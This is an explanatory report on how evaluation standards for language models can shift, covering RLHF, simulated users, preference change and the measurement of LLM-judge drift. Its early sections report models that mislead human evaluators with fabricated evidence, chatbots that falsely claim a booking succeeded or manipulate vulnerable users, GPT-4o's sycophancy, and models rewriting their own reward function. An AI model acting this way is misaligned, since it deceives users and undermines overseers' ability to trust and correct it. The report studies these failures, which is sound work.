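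*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern in text versions of gridworld tasks. Training models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward widened the gap between that reward and a hidden measure of what the designers wanted.

### Evaluators misled by trained models

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether such training also fools people. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. Both tasks had a fixed standard of correctness. People working without time limits set the correct answers to the questions, and each program had a full set of tests.

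For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained a model with about 7 billion parameters against two reward models. One had learned from evaluations of answers to such questions, and the other from general preferences collected on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded a second model of similar size when its code passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule after observing that evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests of their own.

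Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. Nobody saw the same question twice.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
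|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After training, the question-answering model made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540), so their failures were not due to a lack of effort.

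The evaluators in this study made errors, but there is little sign that their standard changed. They wanted correct answers throughout, and Wen and colleagues could identify the errors because the correct answers stayed fixed. The models never received these evaluators' ratings during training, so they could not have changed the evaluators' standards then. Reading the outputs could have made the evaluators more lenient during the study, which had no repeated anchor to check for this. But general leniency would not explain why they accepted so many more wrong outputs from one version than from the other, since the same people judged both without knowing which was which.

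The programming result is partly due to the reward, which gave full marks for passing two easy tests and nothing for handling harder cases. However, this rule's verdicts correlated with human evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as well as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). When Wen and colleagues based the reward on the correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. The time limits probably matter too, and the study did not test more or less capable evaluators.

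### Simulated users who can be manipulated

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users instead of paid evaluators. Language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot towards the top sixteenth of its conversations and away from the bottom sixteenth, then collected new conversations.

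One of the four settings was booking tickets. The booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see the error, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked about problems such as gambling or drinking, and the chatbot learned to encourage the habit in users who would reward it for doing so, even when they made up only 2% of users. It identified them from descriptions of their character and behaved properly with everyone else. In a variant where half the users rewarded this encouragement and differed from the rest only in favourite colour, the chatbot learned to identify them by that colour.

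Safeguards helped only partly. Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of travelling instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training.

The standard mostly could not have changed in this experiment, because the models that played the users received no training. They would have rated the same conversation the same way in the first round and the last. Williams and colleagues therefore call the result "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper, more lasting influence, such as changing a user's preferences or values.

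The risky-decisions setting comes closer to a shift. A user who is unsure whether to try something, such as online bingo, asks the chatbot for advice. If the user goes ahead, the simulation gives them a good experience, and they may rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The same later reply can score higher because of the chatbot's earlier advice, an output-driven shift within one conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks so that more users would go ahead.

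Williams and colleagues wrote this link between action and rating into the simulation and describe it as unrealistic. The simulation shows that training can find and exploit such a link, but it doesn't show how common such links are among real users. The targeting result depends on a weaker assumption, that a small minority of real users reward harmful answers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

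OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model that real users were then talking to in the company's chatbot, ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

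The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. Its tests before the release generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update.

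OpenAI changed the reward function in this case, and nothing in its account suggests that the model's outputs caused the change. There is also no evidence that users' standards shifted. They may have preferred agreeable answers all along, as in the analysis by Shapira and colleagues. Users' ratings were a poor guide to what OpenAI wanted, partly because they recorded immediate reactions. In its first statement, reposted on its community forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT evolves. The company published no figures on how much weight the new signal had, so outsiders can't separate its effect from those of the other changes.

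The bad outputs in this episode did later lead OpenAI to change its standard for releasing models. It began adding tests for sycophancy and decided that problems of behaviour and personality could block a release. This was closer to discovery than to accommodation, because OpenAI's written guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, and the outputs showed that the company was not testing for it.

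### Evidence that the standard itself can move

In all three cases, a fixed taste or a fixed weakness can explain most of the result. Some newer studies, such as the experiments by Cheng and colleagues on flattering answers mentioned earlier, look for changes in the users. According to the review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), validation from a chatbot also altered people's judgements of responsibility and their intentions to repair matters. Someone whose view of a quarrel has changed may also rate the next piece of advice differently. To test this, researchers would need to ask people to rate the same advice with and without the earlier flattery.

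In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask language models for advice every day for five days. Some used an ordinary model, and others used one that remembered earlier conversations or drew on a survey about them. Several changes in how people interacted with the models came mainly from repeated exposure rather than personalisation. A user's ratings on the first and fifth days may therefore differ because the user has changed, even if the model has stayed the same. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters may also share a bias because they work under the same conditions.

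Language models have also directly changed the standard used to assess them, though only in an artificial setting. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to do so. They did this in fewer than 1% of attempts on tasks kept out of training, but further training against gaming and for harmlessness did not eliminate the behaviour. According to the review, the conditions that produced it may not arise naturally.

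## Whose standard should count when preferences change

Suppose a chatbot has changed what its user values. Its developers could judge its answers as the user would have judged them before the change, as the user judged them during it, or as the user judges them now. They could also try to judge the answers as the user would today if the chatbot had never existed. Depending on which standard they use, they could reach opposite conclusions about the same behaviour.

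*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll, Davis Foote and colleagues, gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Whether the assistant orders the food or refuses, it overrules either her earlier or her later preference. An assistant that had learned to maximise her later satisfaction might instead soothe her worries about her health until she enjoyed fast food without guilt.

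The teacher who dropped the deduction for missing citations could ask which grading scheme better measured the quality of the essays. But if what is good for Alice depends on what she wants, there may be no standard outside her own changing judgement.

### A decision process in which the judge can change

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states of the world, the possible actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to another, and a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process by adding a parameter θ for the person's cognitive state, which covers everything that affects their evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. When the system takes action a_t in state s_t, the transition function

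T(s_(t+1), θ_(t+1) | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

gives the probability of each next state and each next θ, so an action can change the person as well as the world. Every θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_(t+1)), which scores a step as the person would in that cognitive state. The reward function of the current θ corresponds to M_t in the earlier notation, and the part of T that updates θ corresponds to F.

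In practice, R_θ is whatever the best available method of reward learning would infer from the person at that moment, and it may reflect more than their values. Someone who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want another one, and the method may record this as a new reward function. Carroll and colleagues leave open which changes in R_θ are real changes of preference.

A process is "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have. In the main example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, a system can show him conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his original state. Bob's original reward function gives +10 for inaction and −100 for conspiracy content. His reward function as a conspiracy theorist gives −100 for inaction and +100 for conspiracy content. Under the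 first, the optimal policy is never to show him such content, and under the second it is always to show it, whatever his current state.

Most people would probably side with the original Bob, but consider a second example with the same rewards and transitions. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. The tired Diana doesn't want nudges. Once energised, she wants them, even for times when she is tired. Many people would side with the energised Diana, although others would object that the trainer should respect her wish to be left alone when she is tired. A formula that uses only rewards and transitions must give the same verdict in both cases, so it can't favour both the original Bob and the energised Diana.

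Treating θ as part of the state and writing one reward function that depends on it does not help either. Carroll and colleagues prove that once designers have chosen how to score a whole history, they can always rewrite the problem as an ordinary Markov decision process by including the history in the state. The rewritten process contains the designers' choice of whose judgement counts but does not justify it.

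### Eight ways to choose the judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Most of them maximise an expected total of the form

R_θ(s_0, a_0, s_1) + … + R_θ(s_(H−1), a_(H−1), s_H)

where H, the horizon, is the number of steps that count. The objectives differ mainly in which θ scores each step.

They test the objectives on several invented cases. Besides Bob, the most instructive is Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He never pursues this on his own, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he did become a poet, he would dislike the life. The table gives the best plan for each man under each objective, assuming Bob starts in his original state and the horizon is at least three steps.

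| Objective | Who scores each step | Shows Bob conspiracies? | Pushes Derek to write? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person as they are at that step | Yes | No |
| Myopic | The person as they are now, counting only the next step | No | Yes |
| Final | The person as they are at the end | Yes | Yes, until the last step |
| Initial | The person as they were at the start | No | Yes |
| Natural-shifts | The person as they would have been at that step without the system's actions | No | Yes |
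| Constrained real-time | As for real-time, but the plan may not alter how the person changes | No | No |
| Privileged | One version of the person, whom the designers choose | If they choose the altered Bob | If they choose the ambitious Derek |
| ParetoUD | Every version, none of whom may do worse than under inaction | No | No |

### Scoring each step as it happens

The real-time objective is appealing because the person at each moment is the one who has to live through that moment. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks come close to following this objective, because users click on what they want at the time. In Bob's case, the best plan can change with the horizon. If the system never shows him conspiracies, he stays in his original state and all three standards in the next table give the same total.

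| Steps | Never show | Always show, real-time standard | Always show, final standard | Always show, initial standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 100 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 200 | −200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 300 | −300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | 1,000 | −1,000 |

By the real-time standard, changing Bob is a good plan only over three or more steps. It puts the system 110 points behind after the first step but gains 90 points on each later step.

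A defender of real-time scoring could reply that these rewards must be wrong. If becoming a conspiracy theorist were that bad for Bob, the original Bob should penalize it more as the horizon grows. But then the altered Bob could exaggerate too, and each could keep raising his scores forever to outweigh the other's. Adding their scores also assumes that 100 points from one Bob represents as much benefit as 100 points from the other, and philosophers and economists dispute such comparisons.

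Another of the paper's examples is harder to defend because both versions of the person prefer inaction. The original gives 5 points for inaction and 0 for influence, while the altered version gives 25 for inaction and 20 for influence. Over three steps, inaction earns 15 points. Influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, although each version would score this plan 10 points below inaction. In the two-term identity, the output term is −10 and the standard term is +40, so the plan earns more only because the altered version scores more generously.

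### Why neither long nor short horizons are safe

Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about long horizons for simple processes with no randomness and two reward functions, where the second can permanently replace the first. Suppose that after the change, some policy earns more per step in the long run, as scored by the changed person, than any policy that avoids the change earns as scored by the original person. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every optimal policy under the real-time objective causes the change, because the gain per step keeps adding up while the loss of reward from causing the change is limited and happens only once. Bob's case falls outside the theorem because inaction restores him, but the arithmetic is similar.

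A short horizon removes some of these incentives. If it takes ten steps to change someone's mind, a system that plans five steps ahead can't do it within its plan. Other changes may be possible in five steps but not bring enough benefit by then to be worth the effort. The myopic objective is the extreme case: it ignores everything after the next step, which is meant to leave no incentive to change the person.

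A system that looks only one step ahead can serve users badly. It recommends clickbait, because a user enjoys a misleading headline now and only later trusts the recommendations less. A system that looks further ahead can account for that lost trust, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. If Bob already believes conspiracy theories, the one-step system also keeps showing him conspiracy content, because at every step he rates more of it +100 and inaction −100.

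Lengthening the horizon to get rid of clickbait could bring other problems, such as a system learning to make users addicted, a strategy that takes many steps. Testing at a few horizons might not reveal the danger. In one constructed case, influence first becomes possible at a horizon of 2 steps but is optimal only at horizons from 6 to 15, so a designer who tested horizons of 5 and 20 steps would find no incentive to influence users.

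It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is effectively planning. In 2016, YouTube chose each video by how long it expected the user to keep watching during the session. Such a system makes one choice at a time, but a session's length also depends on later videos. Carroll and colleagues argue that if developers keep retraining the system on the sessions it produces, and its predictions are accurate enough, its choices will approach those of a system that plans the whole session. They acknowledge that real predictions are hard to get right and that users and content change in the meantime.

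### Scoring from the end or from the beginning

The final objective uses a person's last preferences to judge everything that came before. The argument for this is that people often understand their experiences better afterwards. For Bob this is worse than real-time scoring, because the system doesn't even incur the initial penalty for converting him. With a horizon of just one step, converting him already earns 100 points instead of 10. For Derek, the assistant's best plan is to keep him writing until the last step and then stop, apparently so that the ambitious Derek returns in time to give the score.

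Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to ordinary RLHF, in which people rate an answer after reading it. An answer that flatters the reader or hides information can influence the rating. Their comparison treats reading a few paragraphs as a change of cognitive state, which they admit stretches the idea of preference change. If each whole answer counts as one step, RLHF looks more like the myopic objective.

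Scoring everything by a person's initial preferences removes the incentive to change those preferences, but the highest-scoring plan can still change them. The initial, ambitious Derek gives high scores to a life of poetry, so the best plan under his standard is to make him a poet and keep him one. This turns him into someone who hates poetry and would give each further step −10. The system gains nothing from the change itself, which is a side effect of the life his initial preferences favour. A small change to the example could make the later Derek arbitrarily unhappy without affecting the score.

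The initial objective can also prevent changes that people would otherwise make. In one hypothetical kitchen game, a player cares about the team's score and enjoys delivering plates of soup, but doesn't yet enjoy handling onions. Doing a task makes the player like it more, and handling a single onion would move their preferences halfway towards onions. A robot that maximises the player's initial preferences might stop them from picking up the first onion, even when picking it up would raise the team's score. Under the real-time objective, the robot might instead block the plates until the player learned to like onions, because each plate of soup needs three onions, which give the player more chances for enjoyment.

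This "lock-in" is more serious outside games. Suppose developers learn a user's preferences at the start of therapy and train a chatbot to satisfy them over many sessions. If the user initially approves of unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage patterns that the user would eventually have questioned. Relearning the user's preferences later may not help, because by then the user may sincerely ask for the same encouragement.

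### The person who would have existed without the system

Both of these objectives judge every moment by the preferences held at one moment. An alternative is to ask how the person would have changed without the system. Carroll and colleagues define an inaction policy, under which the system does nothing at every step, and call the resulting probability distribution over sequences of θ the natural reward evolution. A policy influences the person if it produces a different distribution. This definition covers side effects as well as planned manipulation, so even a system that acts at random influences its user if it changes how the user's preferences develop.

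The natural-shifts objective scores each step by the preferences the person would have had at that step under inaction, much as the counterfactual agent in the previous section used the answer a parent would have given. This avoids some lock-in. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, inaction would return him to his original preferences after one step, so the objective scores every later step by those preferences. The best plan is then to show him one more conspiracy and stop, whereas the initial objective would keep him a conspiracy theorist permanently.

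But Derek would have remained ambitious without the assistant, so each step is still judged by his ambitious preferences, and the assistant still makes him a poet. The same problem arises in the clickbait example. Without clickbait, the user would have kept trusting the recommendations, and a trusting user enjoys clickbait. The system therefore keeps serving clickbait to a user who no longer trusts its recommendations.

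The constrained real-time objective goes further, picking the policy with the highest real-time score among only those that leave the natural evolution unchanged. This rules out all influence and, in most of the paper's examples, doing anything at all. Since θ includes beliefs, a tutor under this constraint could teach very little.

Both objectives require a definition of inaction. Carroll and colleagues note that researchers studying how social media amplify content have compared recommender systems with a chronological feed, random recommendations, other recommender systems and no platform at all. A system could count as influencing its users by one of these comparisons and not by another. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat recommending ordinary news as inaction and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. They respond that designers should be more cautious about influence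 where inaction is especially hard to define. This is reasonable advice, but it doesn't tell designers which baseline to use.

Even a well-defined baseline may not be a good standard. Suppose a man's friends are gradually drawing him into gambling. Without an assistant, he would have become a keen gambler, so the natural-shifts objective would score the assistant's behaviour by a gambler's preferences. The constrained objective would forbid the assistant to talk him out of gambling.

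Measuring the baseline is also difficult. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) draw on decades of psychology to argue that people construct many preferences while answering questions about them. For example, people are more favourable to a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the figures are equivalent. Researchers who try to estimate people's natural preferences by asking what they want may therefore change those preferences. Kanwal and Tran conclude that no system that structures people's interactions is neutral.

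### One privileged judge or a unanimous verdict

The privileged objective scores everything by the one viewpoint that designers believe is right. That viewpoint might be the energised Diana's or an idealised person's. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, for instance, proposed in 2004 that AI should follow what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. In Diana's case, however, designers must first decide which of her viewpoints should count, which is the question the objective was supposed to settle. Choosing a sensible viewpoint isn't enough either, since the ambitious Derek would again favour a life he would come to hate.

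*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains the limits of using better information to decide which preferences should count. If someone wanted fast food because they were mistaken about nutrition, an assistant could aim for what they would want if they knew the facts. But people's values can also change through drift, choice or a transforming experience, and in those cases the later preferences are no more informed or rational than the earlier ones.

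ParetoUD, the eighth objective, requires agreement among all the versions that the person could become, instead of choosing one as the judge. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every version expects at least as high a total from it as from inaction. Among these policies, the objective selects one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other would be better for one version without being worse for another. In the paper's example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor likes both careers equally, and the cook and the teacher each prefer their own, but all three prefer either career to staying stuck. The assistant may therefore encourage either one.

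The requirement is often too strict to allow any help. For Bob, even one piece of conspiracy content lowers the original Bob's total, so only inaction meets the requirement. For the same reason, Diana's trainer can't nudge her. Carroll and colleagues recognise this and suggest that when no action is unambiguously good, designers should consider whether to build the system at all.

The requirement can also be too permissive. In another example, Charlie always drinks one unit of water a day less than his target. He drinks one unit and wants to drink two, so he rates his situation at −1. An assistant can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three units and drinks two. The original Charlie would score this result at 0, but the frightened Charlie, who still misses his target and is now anxious, scores it at −5. ParetoUD still selects this plan because both versions of Charlie prefer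 two units to one. Anxiety lowers the frightened Charlie's score by the same amount however much he drinks.

Carroll and colleagues mark this outcome as hard to assess. It undermines their claim that the objective guarantees no harm to any version of the person, because their test compares outcomes from each version's viewpoint and does not count the harm of becoming that version.

### What makes a change legitimate

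The philosopher Derek Parfit studied these problems in the early 1980s, and the example of the reluctant poet comes from his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). According to Carroll and colleagues, Parfit considered whether people could evaluate their lives as a whole without favouring any particular time, and concluded that they could not in practice because everyone evaluates at some particular time. Carroll and colleagues also describe two theories of rational action from his work. Under the present-aim theory, people should act on their present aims without giving special weight to their future ones. Under the self-interest theory, they should do what is best for them in the long run, even if it conflicts with what they want now.

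The first theory resembles the initial objective, except that people who follow it can consult their new aims whenever they make a new plan. An assistant that followed this theory for Derek would push him to write while he was ambitious and let him stop once he was unhappy. If his ambition returned, the assistant would push him again. The second theory has no clear counterpart among the eight objectives, because "best in the long run" doesn't specify who decides what is best.

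Derek's example also raises the question of whether past desires should count. Someone who wants to swim this evening usually wants to do so only if they still feel like it then. By contrast, Derek wants to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy, so his later unhappiness doesn't show that he was mistaken about what he wanted. If past desires never counted, Alice's request for help with her diet would lose its force as soon as she wanted a burger, but if they always did, an adult would still have some reason to follow a career they dreamed of at ten.

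In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew considers choices such as whether to have a child. His present values might favour remaining child-free, while the values he would have as a parent might favour parenthood. He proposes to treat himself as a collective of selves with different values. In the book that the paper describes, he does this by weighting each self's values and choosing the option with the highest weighted average. Other philosophers doubt that such choices can have a rational basis at all, since the choices change the values by which the person would judge them.

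In a simplified application to Bob, the weights determine what the system should do. With equal weights, inaction averages (10 − 100) ÷ 2 = −45 per step and conspiracy content averages (−100 + 100) ÷ 2 = 0, so the system should show him conspiracies. Inaction wins only if the altered Bob has less than about 35% of the weight. Giving equal weight to a self that the system might create can therefore favor creating that self. Carroll and colleagues add that if people reassess the weights at every decision, even reasonable weights could produce inconsistent plans.

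Similar arguments have arisen over nudges, the small changes by which governments and companies steer people's choices. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein argued that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. Pettigrew replied that a manipulative nudge could itself produce that judgement, and suggested requiring that people approve of the nudge both before and after it. ParetoUD extends this condition to long sequences of actions and to every version of the person that could result.

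All these tests depend on who approves of a change. Nora Ammann's *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of online posts, focuses on how the change comes about. Ammann argues that AI systems must neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* condenses the argument into three premises: values are malleable, some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and AI systems increasingly have the power to affect values. The requirement not to cause illegitimate changes rules out converting Bob. The requirement not to prevent legitimate ones rules out the lock-in of the therapy example, which a simple ban on influence might not prevent.

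In Ammann's preliminary account, a change in someone's values is legitimate largely to the extent that they determine it themselves. This could distinguish Diana's case from Bob's, because Diana stays in control if her trainer explains the benefits of exercise and stops when told to, while Bob does not if a feed quietly replaces his sources of information. But self-determination doesn't settle every case. A person may freely sign an agreement that restricts what they can do next year, knowing that they will object by then, which gives their future self no say.

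Some formal tools could represent how a preference change happened. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) describes reward machines, which can make rewards depend on the order of events, for instance by rewarding dessert only if it follows the main course. A similar rule could reward a preference change only if the user had agreed to it beforehand. Carroll and colleagues also suggest letting reward functions score the change from one θ to another, which their present model doesn't allow. The frightened Charlie could then object to having been frightened. Someone would still have to decide what counts as agreement and whether Charlie's objection should prevail.

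Kanwal and Tran would stop targeting static preferences and try to govern how preferences develop over time. They want this development to be coherent, grounded in evidence, protected against manipulation, empowering under uncertainty and endorsed by people on reflection. They also distinguish immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. In Alice's case, this would let an assistant tell a passing craving from a lasting decision to stop worrying about her diet. Applying these conditions requires much more information than the rewards and transitions in Bob's example, and the demand for evidence would count against converting him. But the problem of timing remains, because a person who endorses a change on reflection must do so either before or after it.

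Groups face a further difficulty because their membership can change. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* notes that an AI system could shift a society's preferences by changing enough individuals or by influencing its demographics. An automated moderator that drove critics away from an online forum would raise average approval without changing anybody's mind. If its designers scored it by the approval of current members, the score would exclude the critics who had left.

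## Fixing a standard and detecting when it moves

Once evaluators have decided whose judgement counts, they have to apply it consistently from year to year, or at least measure how much it has changed. The obvious precaution is to keep a copy of the original standard.

### What a snapshot secures

A snapshot is a copy of a standard frozen at one date. For an LLM judge, it has to include the rubric, the exact model, the prompt wording, the settings that control randomness, the test questions, any comparison set, and the code that turns the judge's reply into a number. Recording only the gist of the prompt may not preserve the judge's behaviour. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of several models score machine learning research proposals. One new version, Mistral-Small 3.2, gave 93% of the proposals in the main pool the same score. Rewording the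 prompt without changing its meaning raised the standard deviation of this model's scores from 0.31 to 0.53, but made no difference to the previous version.

A complete snapshot makes scores comparable. If the standard stays fixed, the standard term is zero, and only the outputs and noise can change the score. The noise can be considerable, because LLM judges usually generate text partly at random. Zhang and Yang ran each frozen judge over the same proposals twice, and for most judges the two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.68 to 0.82. A tau of 1 means the orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

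A frozen standard can become irrelevant. A mark scheme for programming homework that rewards using a certain library will still give comparable marks after everybody has stopped using that library, but the marks will no longer measure anything useful. Freezing a standard also doesn't prevent gaming. The Texarkana contractors taught the answers to a fixed test, and a standard that stays the same for years gives people longer to learn its weaknesses. An evaluator who finds such a weakness has to either leave it in place or fix it and give up comparability with earlier scores.

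Snapshots can also be hard to keep. Anyone can save a copy of an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the parameters, but the developer of a hosted model keeps it on its own servers. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) used 12 hosted models to mark essays, first 977 in Portuguese and then 1,400 in English. Between the two rounds, the provider withdrew one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4, and requests to mark the 12 essays that Sunkavalli used to check each judge's identity then all failed. Nobody relying on that service can now find out what marks this model would have given the English essays. Zhang and Yang add that even a hosted model with a dated version name may not have frozen weights.

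No one can save a copy of a human judge to use later. A school can keep the rubric and sample essays it used to train its graders, but the graders will have read thousands of essays since then.

### Subtracting the change in unchanged items

Evaluators who can't freeze a standard can measure its movement with anchors. They score the anchors at both dates, and subtract the anchors' average change from the change in the outputs:

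estimated improvement = [M_(t+1)(y′) − M_t(y)] − [M_(t+1)(a) − M_t(a)]

Here y and y′ are the old and new outputs, a stands for the anchors, and each M is an average score. Suppose essays averaged 6.0 last year and 6.5 this year, while the average for twenty old essays rose from 5.8 to 6.1 when the school marked them again. The marking appears to have become 0.3 points more generous, which leaves an improvement of 0.2 points in the essays.

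If a school had marked Sunkavalli's Portuguese essays with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and then switched to Sonnet 4.6, the average score would have fallen by 133 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000 without any change in the writing. Correcting each version with 100 anchor essays reduced this false decline to 0.1 points on average, and about 95% of individual corrections came within 13 points of the right answer.

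The estimate equals the output term of the two-term identity only if the anchors' scores change by as much as the new outputs' scores would have changed. This condition can fail if the judge recognises the anchors. A marker who remembers giving an essay 5.8 may give it 5.8 again to be consistent, and a published anchor may have been in an LLM's training data. Zhang and Yang tested recognition by asking each model for the proposal's title and checking the answer. Qwen 3.5 recognised 12% of the proposals and its successor, Qwen 3.6, recognised 29%. The difference between the two versions' scores was 0.155 standard deviations larger on recognised proposals, but these were also older and better, so recognition may not be the cause. Asking the judge whether it recognises an item does not replace this test, because Gemma 3 claimed to recognise 36% of the proposals but could not prove it.

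Even when anchors go unrecognised, their scores may change differently from those of other items. Zhang and Yang compared 48 anchors, many of which they chose as clearly sound or clearly flawed, with a larger pool of ordinary proposals. In the table, a positive number means the newer judge was stricter.

| Old and new judge | Shift on anchors, in standard deviations | Shift on the pool, in standard deviations |
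|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 | −0.31 | −0.33 |
| Gemma 3 and 4 | +0.30 | +0.11 |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | +0.45 | +0.73 |

For Qwen, the anchors give almost exactly the right correction. For GPT, they would undercorrect by about 0.28 standard deviations, and the judge's remaining added strictness would look like a decline in quality. For Gemma, they would overcorrect by about 0.19 and make quality appear to improve, although the uncertainty in both Gemma figures is large enough to cover the difference. These differences are rough because Zhang and Yang divided each shift by the spread of scores in its own set.

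Gemma's strictness changed by different amounts depending on the quality of the proposal. Compared with its predecessor, Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of the proposals, 0.20 more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest. An evaluator who applied a correction based only on weak anchors to strong proposals would be wrong by 1.23 standard deviations. Anchors should therefore cover the whole range of quality, and the evaluator should correct each part of the range separately. This is harder when new kinds of output appear, because anchors chosen earlier can't show how a judge scores them.

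### How small a shift anchors can detect

The change in an anchor's score varies from one anchor to the next. If these changes have a standard deviation of s, the average over m anchors has a standard error of s/√m. For an 80% chance of detecting a shift with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the shift must be about 2.8 standard errors. In Sunkavalli's five comparisons between versions of a judge, s ranged from 47 to 104 points out of 1,000, which gives these approximate limits:

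| Anchors | Smallest detectable shift if s = 47 | Smallest detectable shift if s = 104 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 29 points | 65 points |
| 100 | 13 points | 29 points |
| 400 | 7 points | 15 points |

Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many anchors. Sunkavalli found that 20 anchors gave at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts, which ranged from 45 to 133 points. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points between two versions of Claude Opus, took about 100 anchors.

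Scoring more new outputs doesn't make up for a shortage of anchors. With 20 anchors and s = 104, the correction alone has a standard error of 23 points, and that error remains even if the evaluator marks ten thousand new essays. The two-wave study of research ideas had this problem because it corrected each person's scores with a single repeated idea.

An average can also hide important changes. Mistral-Small 3.2 was more lenient on average than the version it replaced, but subtracting a constant from its scores would be useless because 93% of them are the same. Zhang and Yang therefore propose three checks on a new judge, which take about 200 calls to the model. If the new judge gives more than half the anchors one score, or barely separates sound anchors from flawed ones, the evaluator should not use it. If its ranking of the anchors agrees with the old judge's less than either judge's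 ranking agrees with its own on a second run, the evaluator should rescore everything or keep the old judge. It is safe to correct the average only if the new judge passes these checks.

They set the thresholds after seeing much of their data, and the ranking check is hard to pass. All three of their open-weight replacements failed it on the main pool, including Qwen, whose effect they describe mainly as a shift in the average. An evaluator who followed the rule strictly might rarely reach the subtraction step.

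### Scoring both batches under both standards

If the old and new standards are both still available, an evaluator can score the old and new outputs under each. This is called crossed rescoring, and it provides the new outputs' scores under the old standard, which ordinary marking never produces.

Suppose every essay in a first batch lacks a citation, but only a fifth of those in a second batch do. Before any deduction for missing citations, the first batch would average 6.5 and the second 6.6. The old mark scheme deducts half a point for a missing citation, and the new one deducts nothing.

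| | Old scheme | New scheme |
|---|---|---|
| First batch | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Second batch | 6.5 | 6.6 |

The mark book shows a rise from 6.0 to 6.6. If the evaluator changes the essays first and then the scheme, the essays account for 6.5 − 6.0 = 0.5 points and the scheme for 6.6 − 6.5 = 0.1. Changing the scheme first reverses these shares, because the old essays also score 6.5 under the new scheme. The evaluator can therefore use the same four numbers to attribute nearly all of the rise to either the students or the softer scheme.

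Both calculations are correct. The second batch improved mainly in its citations, so it scores much higher than the first under a scheme that counts citations and slightly higher under one that doesn't. The two orders give the same result only when the change of scheme adds the same amount to both batches. The identity at the start of this report changes the outputs first. An anchor estimate with anchors from the first batch changes the standard first, so it would put the improvement in the essays at only 0.1.

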